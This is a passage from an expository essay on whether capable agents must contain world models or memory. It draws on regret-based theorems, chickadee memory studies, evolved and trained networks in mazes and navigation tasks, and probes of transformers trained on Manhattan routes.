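Suppose the biologist learns that a colleague put ants on the plant last week. The chance of aphids is therefore 80%, and the trip is worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2 on average, so the biologist should go. If she wrongly believes that aphids attract ants, she will think adding ants has left the chance of aphids at its usual 50%. She will then value the trip at 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 and stay at home, which gives her a regret of 2. So if her regret is always below 2, she can't be acting on the wrong explanation.

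An observer can also recover the probabilities from her choices, provided he knows the payoffs. He arranges a lottery. With probability q, the colleague adds ants and does nothing else. Otherwise, she adds ants and removes all the aphids, which makes the trip worth −6. Write E for the average value of the trip when she has only added ants. Under the lottery, the trip is worth

qE − 6(1 − q).

The observer raises q from 0 to 1 and notes when the biologist starts to go. If she chooses perfectly, she switches where the expression equals zero, which here is at q = 0.75, so E must be 6 × 0.25 / 0.75 = 2. If p is the chance of aphids after someone adds ants, then E = 4p − 6(1 − p), which gives p = 0.8. The observer needs three more lotteries to complete the model.

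| Change with probability q | Change otherwise | She switches at q = | What the observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add ants | Add ants, remove aphids | 0.75 | Aphids on 80% of days |
| Remove ants | Remove ants, add aphids | 0.75 | Aphids on 20% of days |
| Add aphids | Add ants, remove aphids | 0.55 | Ants on 50% of days |
| Remove aphids | Remove ants, add aphids | 0.55 | Ants on 50% of days |

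Changing the ants changes the chance of aphids, but changing the aphids leaves the chance of ants at 50%. The observer can conclude that ants bring aphids, although he has only seen the biologist go or stay at home.

If her regret can be as high as 0.4, she may switch anywhere between q = 0.7 and q = 0.8. The observer's estimate of the 80% could then be anything from 75% to 86%. He would still see that ants make a large difference, but he couldn't detect an effect that changed the chance of aphids from 48% to 52%.

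In tasks with more variables, the proof starts with the variables that affect the payoff directly and works back to their causes one at a time. Richens and Everitt also tested the method on simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated tasks with two hidden variables to measure how its errors grow as the agents' regret increases.

### Goals with many steps

Most animals and robots affect the things their success depends on, so this theorem doesn't cover them. Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to such cases, because they excluded them mainly to simplify the proofs. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents whose actions do change their surroundings. They kept the environment's rules fixed and varied the agent's goals.

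The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see the current one. Each action leads from one state to others with fixed probabilities, and every state is reachable from every other. A world model here is an estimate of these probabilities.

A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching a certain state next or eventually, and its depth is the number of steps. A goal can also offer alternatives, as in the paper's example of a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine or find an engineer. An agent with failure rate δ must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent on every goal up to depth n.

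In the proof, the agent faces a kind of bet. Suppose that pressing a lever lights a lamp with probability 0.2. The agent can meet its goal either by stepping left and then lighting the lamp at most k times in ten presses, or by stepping right and then lighting it more than k times. Its first step reveals which alternative it has chosen. The chance of at most one lighting is 38%, so when k is 1 the best agent steps right. The chance of at most two is 68%, so when k is 2 it steps left. An observer who sees the agent switch from right to left when k reaches 2 can estimate the probability as 2/10, or 0.2. The goal has a depth of 21, counting the first step, the ten presses and their ten results.

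Richens and colleagues prove that the error of such an estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)] ),

where p is the true probability. For the lamp, the limits are as follows.

| | Ten presses (depth 21) | 100 presses (depth 201) |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.1 | 0.133 | 0.042 |
| δ = 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.126 |

Deeper goals can make up for poor performance. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one, but at goals of depth 201, must encode the lamp's probability slightly more accurately than the bound requires of a nearly perfect agent at depth 21. These bounds are for the worst case, so the actual error can be smaller. With ten presses and a δ of 0.1, for example, the agent has to switch at exactly two lightings, which gives the right probability.

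The bound allows agents to ignore rare events. If the lamp lights once in 100 presses on average, there is a 90% chance that it won't light in ten presses. The best agent then steps left for every value of k, just as it would if the lamp were broken. An animal could likewise be very good at everyday tasks without knowing that a rare disaster is possible.

The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only one-step goals. An agent with two levers that wants the lamp to light on the next press only has to know which lever is more likely to work. It will choose the same lever whether the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1 or 0.9 and 0.8. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability. The biologist also makes a single choice, but the lotteries force her to weigh one probability against another. Repeated presses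 force the agent with the lamp to do the same.

Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of their method on simulated agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents had learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. At one depth setting, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But the designers had built an explicit model into each agent, which used it to plan, so the experiment does not show that an agent without one would develop it.

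Under this theorem, an agent needs less causal knowledge than under the one about shifts. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can plan perfectly without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. A gardener who can predict how each of her actions will change tomorrow's ants and aphids can pursue any goal that involves them. She doesn't need to know whether ants bring aphids unless something from outside changes one of them.

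### From competent agents to evolution and training

Both theorems assume an agent that is already competent, and neither implies that evolution or training will produce one. Some of the lever-pulling networks that Lange and Sprekeler trained, for example, never learned to explore, although exploring would have earned more reward.

Richens and Everitt argue that training across many environments gives agents an incentive to learn a causal model, but acknowledge that an agent cannot learn one if its training data do not determine which model is correct. The biologist could study a thousand ordinary days and still not know whether ants bring aphids or aphids attract ants. She would need either data from days on which someone had added or removed ants or aphids, or some other knowledge about insects.

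The theorems are also about regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible agent, whereas natural selection depends on how well animals do compared with their rivals. If the best possible squirrel would find 100 nuts and the squirrels in a wood find 40, a mutant that finds 45 will spread, despite a regret of 55. Selection may improve the squirrels further, but it isn't guaranteed to bring them close to 100. Training likewise favours changes that improve a network's current score, and developers often can't calculate its regret because they don't know the best possible score.

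Richens and colleagues suggest that their result could make some prominent evolutionary theories unnecessary. These theories attribute abilities such as planning and imagination to uncertain food supplies or complex social life. The bets in the proof involve only simple navigation by a single agent. If an animal had to get such tasks right the first time, perhaps because failure meant death, it would need a world model, which could then support abilities such as planning and imagination.

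This argument explains why an animal that succeeds at many different goals without practice would have a world model, but not why any animal had to succeed at so many. Uncertain food and clever rivals are possible reasons, so the theorem does not replace those explanations. Danger alone is not enough of a reason, because a jellyfish may die if it fails to flee, yet it faces the same one-step choice every time.

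The theorem about causal models also requires competence under far more shifts than any animal's ancestors faced. A shift can leave an on-off variable alone, fix it on, fix it off, or flip it. That makes 16 combinations for two variables and about a trillion for 20, not counting lotteries. The procedure in the proof uses only some of these, but with 20 variables it would still need to fix each set of 19 in every possible way and observe the agent's choices about the remaining one, which comes to about ten million cases.

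Richens and Everitt reply that an agent that copes with fewer shifts should still have some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. They do not prove this in general. The example of the ants and aphids suggests they are right in simple cases, because responding correctly to one shift, the added ants, was enough to rule out the wrong explanation.

Another worry is that the agent is told what the shift is, while animals and deployed machines often aren't. Richens and Everitt answer that this makes their conclusion stronger. An agent that copes with unannounced shifts could also cope with announced ones by ignoring the announcement, so any knowledge that announced shifts require is also necessary for unannounced ones.

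### A model that nobody consults

Suppose that the biologist goes on holiday and leaves her assistant a sheet listing the 16 possible changes to the ants and aphids, with the average value of the trip after each. For a lottery, the assistant multiplies each value by its probability, adds up the results and makes the trip if the total is positive. His choices are perfect under every shift, so he meets the theorem's conditions with a δ of zero. The observer could run his lotteries on the assistant and recover the whole causal model, including the fact that ants bring aphids, even though that fact isn't on the sheet and the assistant may know nothing about insects.

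The theorems show that a model can be recovered from an agent's behaviour. Richens and Everitt describe the agent's policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. Richens and colleagues state that they prove a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani (2024) makes a related objection to two older results, the good regulator theorem and a similar principle from control theory. He argues that they define "internal model" so loosely that the term covers systems that don't use one. The newer theorems are harder to satisfy trivially. The gardener who never waters would fail their conditions, because nobody could recover any probabilities from her behaviour. But the assistant meets the conditions, so part of the objection still applies to the newer theorems.

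The difference affects whether the agent can take on other tasks. Richens and Everitt suggest that a causal model learned for one purpose could let an agent solve other tasks in the same environment, since anyone who has the model can work out good choices for any payoffs. But the assistant can't do this. If the biologist decides to collect ants instead, the sheet is useless until someone extracts the causal model from it, as the observer did, and uses the model to write a new sheet.

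Richens and colleagues also conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. In reinforcement learning, a model-free method does not build an explicit model of the environment. Their theorem still allows such a method to produce a general agent, but it implies that someone could in principle recover a model of the environment from that agent's behaviour.

However, a sheet of answers soon becomes impractical, since 20 variables would require about a trillion entries. A causal model of the same environment needs at most 160 probabilities if each variable has no more than three direct causes. An agent with limited memory could not store the sheet, so it would have to work out its answers from something more compact, and a causal model is an obvious candidate.

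This is a good reason to expect large and varied tasks to produce models that agents use, but it depends on limits to what the agent can store. The theorems about shifts and goals assume no such limit. Wentworth's theorem does, since it requires the regulator to keep as little information as possible, but it concerns the probabilities of states, not causal structure. The argument is therefore weaker for a very large network, which has room for many separate answers, than for a small brain with limited energy. Researchers can test whether a particular network uses a model only by changing its internal activity and seeing whether its choices change to match.

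### What counts as a hard task

Difficulty in the ordinary sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for training to produce a world model, although people who expect training to produce one often say that the task has to be hard enough. A combination lock with 20 digits is extremely hard to open by trial and error. Once a search has found the combination, an agent can memorise the 20 movements and needs no model of the mechanism, because the task has only one goal and the conditions never change. The bets about the lamp are much easier to win, yet an agent that does well at all of them must encode how often the lever works.

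The theorems apply only to agents that do well across a broad range of goals or changed conditions. If only the goals vary, some must require several steps. These variations must affect what the agent should do. Wentworth requires a task that separates any two sets of probabilities, and Richens and Everitt exclude environments in which one policy is always best.

The seasonal worlds of Heesom-Green and colleagues do not meet this last condition. Extra seasons made foraging harder, but the same rule about colours was correct in every season. The worlds would require more than a fixed rule only if some colours were food in one season and poison in another.

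## When memory is needed: food-storing birds, evolved agents and a forked maze

If things of some colours were food in one season and poison in the next, a forager would have to know which season it was in. It might see a sign, such as snow on the ground, but without one it would have to remember something it had learned earlier. Animals that store food have this problem all winter, because when they hide seeds from thieves, they can no longer see the seeds themselves.

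### Eight feeders on a mountain

The mountain chickadee is a small songbird that stays in the mountains of western North America all year. Welklin, Sonnenberg and colleagues report in *Spatial cognitive ability is associated with longevity in food-caching chickadees* that each bird hides tens of thousands of food items in autumn and depends on them to survive the winter. The locations differ from bird to bird and from year to year, so a bird could not find them by inherited preference, but a seed usually stays where the bird put it. This is close to the pattern that favoured learning in the insect example, where conditions changed between lifetimes and held steady within each one.

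Researchers in California's Sierra Nevada measured memory in wild chickadees by hanging up square frames, each about 1.2 metres across with eight feeders. Every bird in the study wore a leg band with an electronic tag, and each feeder had a motorised door that opened only for the birds assigned to it. A trial began when a bird landed on any feeder and ended when it reached its own, and the researchers counted the wrong feeders it visited first. A bird that checked the feeders in random order, without repeats, would make 3.5 errors on average.

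After four days, the researchers reassigned each bird to a different feeder and tested it for several more days. This task measures reversal learning, the ability to drop an association that no longer holds and learn a new one.

*The causes and consequences of complex behavioral trait variation* (Sonnenberg, 2024) includes a study that Sonnenberg and four colleagues first published in 2019. They looked for natural selection on memory in three ways. First, they compared adults with birds in their first year. The adults made fewer errors in the original task, by about one standard deviation. Second, they compared the same birds in two successive years and found no significant change, so practice probably does not explain the adults' advantage. Finally, they followed 62 first-year birds. The 37 that were still alive the next year had made fewer errors than the 25 that had disappeared, by 0.6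 standard deviations over the whole task and by 0.88 over the first 20 trials.

The researchers assumed that the missing birds were dead. This is reasonable because chickadees settle in one place during their first autumn and stay there, and the team detects more than 95% of living birds each year.

The results for reversal learning are harder to explain. Adults did better than first-year birds here too, but individual birds did not improve between years, and survivors had not done significantly better than the birds that disappeared. Adults should have no advantage in an ability that neither improves with age nor helps birds survive. Perhaps the two age groups differed for some other reason, or the samples were too small to show a real effect. Either possibility is a reason not to rely on the age comparison alone for spatial memory, where the comparison between survivors and missing birds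 is better evidence.

Welklin and colleagues later extended the work from one year to whole lives. They tracked 227 chickadees whose memory they had tested, and the birds lived 2.1 years on average and 8 at most. Their model predicts an average lifespan of 3.1 years for birds with the best spatial memory and 1.2 years for those with the worst. The link between memory and lifespan remained when they excluded birds that died in their first winter, so it is not due only to the early deaths found in the first study. A pair of chickadees breeds once a year and lays about seven eggs, so two extra years could greatly increase the number of descendants.

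Some of these birds were already several years old when the researchers first tested them, which would create a false link between memory and lifespan if memory improved with age. But the first study found no improvement between the first and second years, and Welklin and colleagues obtained similar results when they used each bird's average score over all the years it took part.

### What the correlation leaves open

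The chickadees' memory ability was not randomly assigned, so being well fed might make a bird both learn faster and be more likely to survive, without its memory affecting its survival.

The reversal task provides a partial check on this. It used the same feeders and food, so a general difference in health or hunger should have affected scores on both tasks. Welklin and colleagues found no significant link between reversal learning and lifespan. They also found that scores on the two tasks were unrelated, and concluded that the tasks measure different abilities. Alternatively, reversal scores may be noisier, since they also depend on how firmly a bird had learned the first location, and this noise could hide a link with lifespan.

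Food from the feeders probably doesn't explain why the better learners survived. Every bird got a seed at the end of each trial, however many errors it made, and birds that learned quickly in the first 20 trials did not complete more trials overall.

In *Animal Cognition*, a commentary on the 2019 study, Thornton and Boogert say there is compelling evidence that spatial memory could come under selection in chickadees, but that definitive evidence for the evolution of local adaptations for food storing is still lacking. They would like researchers to track birds as they hide and recover food, to find out whether those that do well at feeders also recover their seeds efficiently. Until this is done, the explanation for the longer lives is plausible but untested.

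They also discuss a study of New Zealand robins, another food-storing bird. Males with better spatial memory raised more young, possibly because they were better at finding large prey for their chicks. Females' memory was about as good, but it had no detectable link to their breeding success. A food-storing animal may therefore benefit from good spatial memory in ways other than finding its stored food.

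For selection to change a population, offspring must also inherit the trait. Vámos, McCallum and Shaw (2025), in *The heritability of spatial memory and caching behaviour in a food-storing bird*, point out that researchers have studied the inheritance of cognition much less than its link to survival, and that results from wild animals are mixed. Welklin and colleagues, citing two studies of mountain chickadee genetics, report that spatial learning and memory are highly heritable in these birds. If they are right, the chickadees are one of the most complete cases of selection on memory in the wild, since the ability varies, offspring inherit it and birds with greater ability live longer.

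Birds can also recover food without a detailed memory. *Flexible use of memory by food-caching birds* describes chickadees that hid and recovered food in a laboratory arena. Individual birds had lasting preferences for certain parts of the arena, and their distance from a site also affected their choices. Neither habit required a bird to remember what was in each site. A bird that always hides food in its favourite places can find some of it again by searching those places. The preferences also reduce how much the bird has to remember, and because they differ between birds, a neighbour is less likely to search the same sites.

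A better memory may also change where a bird hides its food. In *Individual variation in spatial reference memory influences cache site choice*, Vámos and Shaw (2025) found that New Zealand robins with better spatial memory travelled further to hide food. Spreading food widely is thought to protect it from thieves, so a bird with a good memory may lose less food and also find more of what remains. Comparing how well birds find food hidden in the same places would miss any reduction in theft.

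Welklin and colleagues note that their results do not match the cognitive buffer hypothesis, because reversal learning, a common measure of flexibility, did not predict how long a chickadee lived. They suggest that storing food makes the environment more predictable for the bird. A chickadee with a reliable store of seeds does not need to find a new source of food each time the weather changes, even though snow may cover the forest for an unknown number of weeks.

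### How long to remember

In a changing world, an animal does better if it forgets old experience. But a bird that judges a feeding site only by its latest visit will often mistake bad luck for a real change.

In *Constructing stability*, Lee, Flack and Krakauer (2024) model this trade-off between remembering and forgetting. They find that the best memory length increases with how long conditions last, but less than proportionally.

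A simple invented calculation shows how this can happen. A bird estimates the quality of a site by averaging its last m daily visits. Averaging reduces the error from luck, which we can set at 1/m. But old visits may date from before the site changed, and this adds an error of m/T, where T is the number of days for which conditions typically last. The total error is

1/m + m/T,

which is smallest when m is the square root of T. If conditions last 100 days, the bird should average its last 10 visits. If they last 400 days, it should average its last 20. Conditions have become four times as stable, but the best memory is only twice as long, because the first few visits remove most of the error from luck and each further visit removes less. Other assumptions would give a different curve from the square root.

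This calculation concerns a quantity that the bird estimates from repeated, unreliable experience. But the bird learns a seed's location from a single experience and can use it until the seed is gone. How long a memory should last therefore depends on what is remembered as well as on how quickly the world changes.

Lee and colleagues also let organisms alter how quickly their environment changes. In their model, organisms reduce or stabilise change when they can keep the benefits of their learning to themselves. When others share those benefits, organisms that degrade the common environment evolve instead. A chickadee's hidden seeds resemble the first case, as long as few thieves find them. They also illustrate Bedau's objection to treating the environment as fixed, since the bird's behaviour in autumn creates the conditions it uses memory to deal with in winter.

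### Blocks that drift as they fall

In a simulation, a researcher can decide what an agent senses and what it has to remember. In one simple task, an agent moves left or right beneath a falling block and should catch small blocks and avoid large ones. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012) uses a version in which a block can start from 20 positions and drifts steadily left or right as it falls. The agent's sensors give one of eight patterns, some of which fit both a small block and a large one, so the agent has to work out the block's size and direction.

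Suppose the sensors show a block directly overhead. If the block is drifting left, the agent has to move left to catch it, and if it is drifting right, the agent has to move right. The sensors show the same thing in both cases. An agent that remembers where the block was one step earlier can tell them apart, because the change in position gives the direction. It needs to record only whether the block is going left or right, and perhaps whether the block is large or small.

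Whether an agent needs memory depends on its sensors. An agent with a sensor for direction, and enough other sensors to measure the block's position and full width at once, could choose its best move from the current observation alone, so memory would add nothing. A designer deciding whether a task requires memory therefore has to consider the agent's sensors as well as the task's difficulty. An evolving lineage could in principle solve the problem either way, depending on whether mutations produce a better sensor or a useful memory first, and on the resources each requires.

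An intermediate solution is for the agent to use its position as a record of its past. If it habitually moves to one side of any block it has identified as large, it can later respond to the block's size without storing it internally. This is hard to rule out just by observing that the agent succeeds, because its movements are part of its perception in this task.

*The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence* (2018) describes the block task as requiring memory. It uses simulated evolution to produce three types of controller: two types of neural network and a network of logical elements called a Markov Brain. All three can retain information from one step to the next, so the experiment compares how each type represents the blocks internally. Testing whether memory is necessary would also require controllers that cannot retain information,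 and ideally several sets of sensors.

### Bets that punish forgetting

In the block task, it is easy to see why two situations that look the same call for different moves. Nayebi (2026) proves a general theorem about such cases in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. The earlier theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues about goals with many steps applies to agents that can always see the current state of the world. Nayebi extends the approach to agents that see only part of it and have to rely on their history.

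He treats prediction as betting on tests, each consisting of a series of actions and a possible result. The agent bets on whether the result will follow, the actions are then performed, and the agent wins if it was right. Its regret is the proportion by which its chance of winning falls short of the best possible chance.

A hypothetical chickadee has hidden a seed in either a pine or a fir, and snow now makes the two trees look the same. The bird bets on whether searching the pine will turn up a seed. If it used the pine, the chance of success is 90% rather than 100%, because a thief may have taken the seed. If it used the fir, the chance is 10% rather than zero, because another bird may have left a seed in the pine. A bird that remembers using the pine should bet on success, which wins 90% of the time. Betting on failure would win only 10% of the time, for a regret of 1 − 0.1/0.9, or about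 0.89.

In general, if the better bet wins with probability ½ + γ, always making the worse bet gives a regret of

c = 4γ / (1 + 2γ).

Now suppose that the bird's memory is the same after both histories, so it must bet the same way after both. If it bets on success with probability b, it is wrong with probability 1 − b when it used the pine and b when it used the fir. These add up to 1, so on average the bird makes the wrong bet half the time, and its average regret is c/2, or about 0.44, whatever b is.

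Most bets will not depend on which tree the bird used. Nayebi therefore considers pairs of histories that end with the same observation and draws tests at random. Let q be the proportion of draws in which the agent's memory merges the two histories although the test calls for opposite bets, each better by a margin of at least γ. His theorem states that the agent's average regret is at least

q·c/2.

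When γ is 0.4 and q is 0.5, c is about 0.89 and the regret is at least 0.22. The table gives the minimum regret for other values.

| Better bet wins at least | γ | c | Minimum regret if q = 0.5 | Minimum regret if q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.083 | 0.0017 |
| 75% of the time | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.167 | 0.0033 |
| 90% of the time | 0.4 | 0.89 | 0.222 | 0.0044 |

The theorem also implies that if an agent's average regret is 0.05 and γ is 0.4, its memory merges histories that call for opposite bets in at most about 11% of draws.

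Richens and colleagues assume that an agent does well at every goal up to a certain depth. Nayebi assumes only that it does well on average, and he allows it to choose partly at random. This is closer to how machine learning works, since training usually improves an average score. But an agent that does well on average can still forget something important if it rarely needs it. The last column of the table shows how little regret is guaranteed when merged histories matter in one draw out of a hundred. Such a small loss might go undetected in training. An animal, however, could die on that one occasion, which would reduce its fitness far more than losing one bet in a hundred.

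A more basic limit is that the theorem doesn't require an agent to make distinctions that no test depends on. A chickadee that only has to choose between the pine and the fir doesn't need to remember how hard the wind was blowing when it hid the seed. Nayebi acknowledges this, and it also applies to training. If every task in a training set can be solved from the current observation, good results on any number of those tasks are not evidence of memory.

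Nayebi proves that even when a test depends on the past, an agent's choices in single bets are not generally enough to determine the probabilities, just as a choice between two levers was not. An observer can recover them by offering the agent choices between the test and lotteries with various known odds, as with the biologist and her ants. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the recovered probabilities are typically off by at most 0.05.

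The theorem does not specify what form the memory takes, so the bird need not have a map of the forest. The bird's lasting preferences about where to hide food also reduce how much it has to remember. A bird that always uses pines never has a history in which it used the fir, so it does not have to remember which of the two it used.

### A maze with swapped buttons

An agent sometimes has to remember how the world currently works. A person driving an unfamiliar rental car may have to find out which way to push a lever and then remember it for the rest of the drive. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Yamin, Deka and colleagues study agents that face several conditions, in which the world works differently, without being told which one they are in.

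Their theorem concerns two conditions in which the agent reaches the same place with the same goal but needs to act differently. If the agent does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory at that place must differ between them. The required difference depends on how close the agent is to the best possible score, how likely it is to reach the place and how much a wrong action lowers its score. For example, suppose the agent always reaches the place, a wrong action lowers its score by 0.5 and it falls short of the best score by 0.05 in each condition. If we ignore the discount on later rewards, its memory states in the two conditions can overlap by at most 20%, because with more overlap it would choose wrongly too often.

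They illustrate this with ForkWorld, a small maze in which a corridor leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The agent always knows its position and which end it should reach. The "up" and "down" controls work normally in half of the cases and are swapped in the other half, so that pressing "up" moves the agent down. Nothing in the corridor shows whether the controls are swapped. Reaching the correct end earns 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.01.

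To go up from the fork, an agent must press "up" in one condition and "down" in the other. It can find out which condition it is in by pressing either button and seeing where it goes. If it ends up in the wrong arm, it can return to the fork and press the other button, provided it remembers what happened.

The researchers trained networks with and without memory and then tried to predict the condition from each network's internal activity at the fork. On the first visit, the predictions were right 48% of the time for all the networks, no better than chance. On later visits, they were right 97% to 100% of the time for the networks with memory and 50% for the network without it. So the networks with memory had no information about the condition until they tried a button, and then they stored the result.

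This fits the idea behind the theorem, but ForkWorld does not strictly satisfy the theorem's conditions. Yamin and colleagues measure an agent against the best possible score in each condition, which requires pressing the correct button straight away. No agent can do that in both conditions, since nothing before the fork shows which condition it is in. If it presses "up" with some fixed probability, it will fall short in at least one condition by more than the theorem permits. A maze with a coloured lamp in the corridor to indicate the condition would be a more exact test. An agent could then get the best score in both conditions, but only by remembering the lamp when it reached the fork.

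A second theorem concerns how much of the world an agent's memory describes. If the memory is good enough to predict each action's score for a range of simple one-step goals, then someone could use it to reconstruct approximately what each action does. This follows quite directly from the assumption, because an agent that can value the goal "be one square higher after this action" already has to know how likely the action is to move it up. The theorem is therefore most useful for showing which goals the range must include. It leaves open whether an agent trained on ordinary goals will have such a memory.

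The researchers tried to reconstruct the effects of actions at the fork from their trained networks. With one of the recurrent networks, the error was 17%, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common result. With the network that had no memory, the error was 28%, the same as for guessing. Memory therefore contained useful information about how the controls worked, although the reconstruction was far from perfect.

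### Why a network with the answer still failed

The final scores depend on more than memory. Yamin and colleagues trained eight networks of each type for 5,000 episodes. The table shows the success rate averaged over both goals and both conditions.

| Network | Information available | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Current position and goal | 0.19 |
| Short history | A window of three steps, with the actions taken | 0.88 |
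| Recurrent | Positions so far | 0.75 |
| Recurrent | Positions and actions so far | 0.78 |
| No memory, told the condition | Current position, goal and condition | 1.00 |
| Recurrent, told the condition | Everything above | 0.78 |

The network without memory had a success rate of only 0.19, while an agent that always pressed "up" at the fork and carried on in the same direction would have reached 0.50. According to Yamin and colleagues, the trained network got contradictory feedback at the fork, because the same button was right in one condition and wrong in the other. It never settled on a choice, and it often hesitated there or went back down the corridor until time ran out. The shortfall is a failure of training, and a better training method might have avoided it without adding memory.

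They also state that no agent without memory can succeed more than half the time. This is true of an agent that cannot leave whichever arm it enters, but an agent that can turn back can do better by acting partly at random. In an invented version of the maze, the vertical arms are two squares long and there is no time limit. The agent's goal is to reach the upper end. At the fork, it presses "up" ten times out of eleven. In the first square of the lower arm, it presses "down" 99 times out of 100, and in the first square of the upper arm, it is equally likely to press either button.

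If the controls are normal, this agent usually enters the upper arm and soon reaches the end. If they are swapped, it usually enters the lower arm, but then pressing "down" takes it back up to the fork. This repeats until it happens to press "down" at the fork and enters the upper arm. It reaches the right end about 83% of the time in both conditions without remembering anything. But when the controls are swapped, it takes about 37 steps on average after reaching the fork, while an agent with memory needs at most four. An agent therefore needs memory to get a high score in this maze within a short time, but not to beat chance.

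The most successful network with memory was also the simplest. Its three-step window was long enough to include the attempt and its result, and it did not have to learn what to store. It would fail if the agent had to walk down a long corridor between trying a button and making its next choice, because the attempt would no longer be in the window. A recurrent network could in principle retain the result for as long as necessary, but it would have to learn to do so during training.

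The last row of the table suggests that this is difficult. The recurrent network that was given the condition did not need memory, and a network without memory solved the maze perfectly with the same information. Yet the recurrent network succeeded only 78% of the time, the same as the recurrent network that had to discover the condition. With only eight networks of each type, the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that hiding the condition made the recurrent networks do worse. Part of their shortfall came from the difficulty of training a network with memory.

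## What has been found inside trained neural networks

The recurrent networks in ForkWorld often failed because learning to use a memory was hard. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger navigation experiment, in which agents were trained to find their way through houses without sight, hearing or touch. The training succeeded, so the researchers could examine what the memory contained.

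### Finding the way without sight

The agents moved through simulated copies of real buildings. At every step, an agent received the coordinates of its goal, its position relative to its starting point and the direction it was facing. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It succeeded if it stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal. The hidden state was the layout of the walls. An agent could detect a wall only by trying to move forward and finding that its position had not changed as it should.

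The agents used a standard recurrent network with no component designed to hold a map. They were rewarded for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it. After about two billion steps of practice, they reached the goal on 95% of trips through 18 buildings they had never been in. Their average efficiency, measured as the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the agent's route, was 63%, with failed trips counted as zero. A simple rule of heading for the goal and following any wall in the way scored only 46%, even with outside help choosing left or right at each wall.

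These agents almost never reached the goal when their memory was limited to the current step. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, during which an agent travels 89 metres on average. The 1,000-step figure may overstate how much memory the task requires, because the agents had learned with unlimited memory and then lost part of it. Agents trained with a short memory from the start did better than the original agents limited to the same length, but even with 256 steps they did not match the original agents with unlimited memory.

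When Wijmans and colleagues instead trained agents in a single house with fixed coordinates, the agents memorised the shortest routes. They were about 99% efficient in that house but never reached the goal in a new one. Training could store the routes in the network's weights because the house never changed, whereas agents trained in many different houses needed a memory that could record a new layout.

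### What a probe can show

A probe is a separate program that a researcher trains to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. In the simplest case here, the probe predicted whether the agent had just hit a wall. It multiplied each of the 3,072 numbers in the agent's memory by a weight, added up the results and predicted a collision if the total was high enough. Wijmans and colleagues fitted the weights on some recorded steps and tested the probe on others, where it was right 98% of the time. A probe that used only ten of the numbers was right 96% of the time.

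A more elaborate probe, itself a neural network, drew a floor plan from the agent's memory at the end of a trip. The researchers scored each plan by dividing the area where it overlapped the true plan by the total area the two covered. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for plans drawn from the memory of an untrained network moved along the same routes.

The untrained network is an important control because an elaborate probe can infer much of the layout itself. For example, it can learn that houses have corridors and then draw a second wall wherever it finds evidence of one wall. The comparison used the same probe design for both networks, so the extra 20 points reflect what the agent learned.

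Even a very accurate probe shows only that information can be decoded from a network's activity, not that the network uses it. In Pearl's terms, this is evidence at the level of association. A hiker's muddy boots may reveal which path she took, but she doesn't use them to find her way. To show that a network uses the information, a researcher has to intervene on the network's activity.

After an agent had reached its goal in a house, Wijmans and colleagues gave its final memory to a second agent and placed that agent at the original starting point. They had trained the second agent to navigate with such memories, but it had never been in that house. Its efficiency was 85%, compared with 63% for the first agent.

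Part of this gain arises because the researchers left out trips on which the first agent had failed. A fairer comparison is with agents that started with an empty memory or the memory of an untrained network, which scored 13 points lower than the second agent. The transplanted memory was equally useful for the return journey. It also let the second agent cut across spaces the first had never entered, so it held more than a list of the first agent's moves.

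The memory was also selective. Many first trips included loops that led nowhere, and the probes recovered the agent's positions less accurately during those loops than at other times. This is consistent with Nayebi's theorem, which requires an agent to remember only what its tasks depend on.

Whether a map appears also depends on the agent's senses. Wijmans and colleagues tried to draw floor plans from the memories of agents with a depth camera. Plans from an untrained network scored slightly higher on the overlap measure (42.9% against 40.1%), but plans from the trained network scored higher on a measure that gives equal weight to open and blocked areas (61.8% against 53.1%). An agent that can see a wall has less need to remember it. They suspect that training produces a map only when there is no easier solution.

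### Taxi directions and an impossible map

The blind agents were rewarded for reaching a place, whereas a language model learns mainly by predicting the next item in a sequence, and it is less obvious that this requires a map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the question in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

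The researchers trained transformers on sequences that gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions from one to the other. One network learned from the shortest routes between real taxi pick-up and drop-off points. Another learned from the shortest routes after the researchers had randomly altered street lengths to imitate traffic. A third learned from random walks.

By the usual checks, all three networks had learned the map. The next turn they predicted was almost always legal, and a probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

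But a program can pass the legal-turn test while storing nothing about its situation. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that has 1,000 rows and in which players keep going until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

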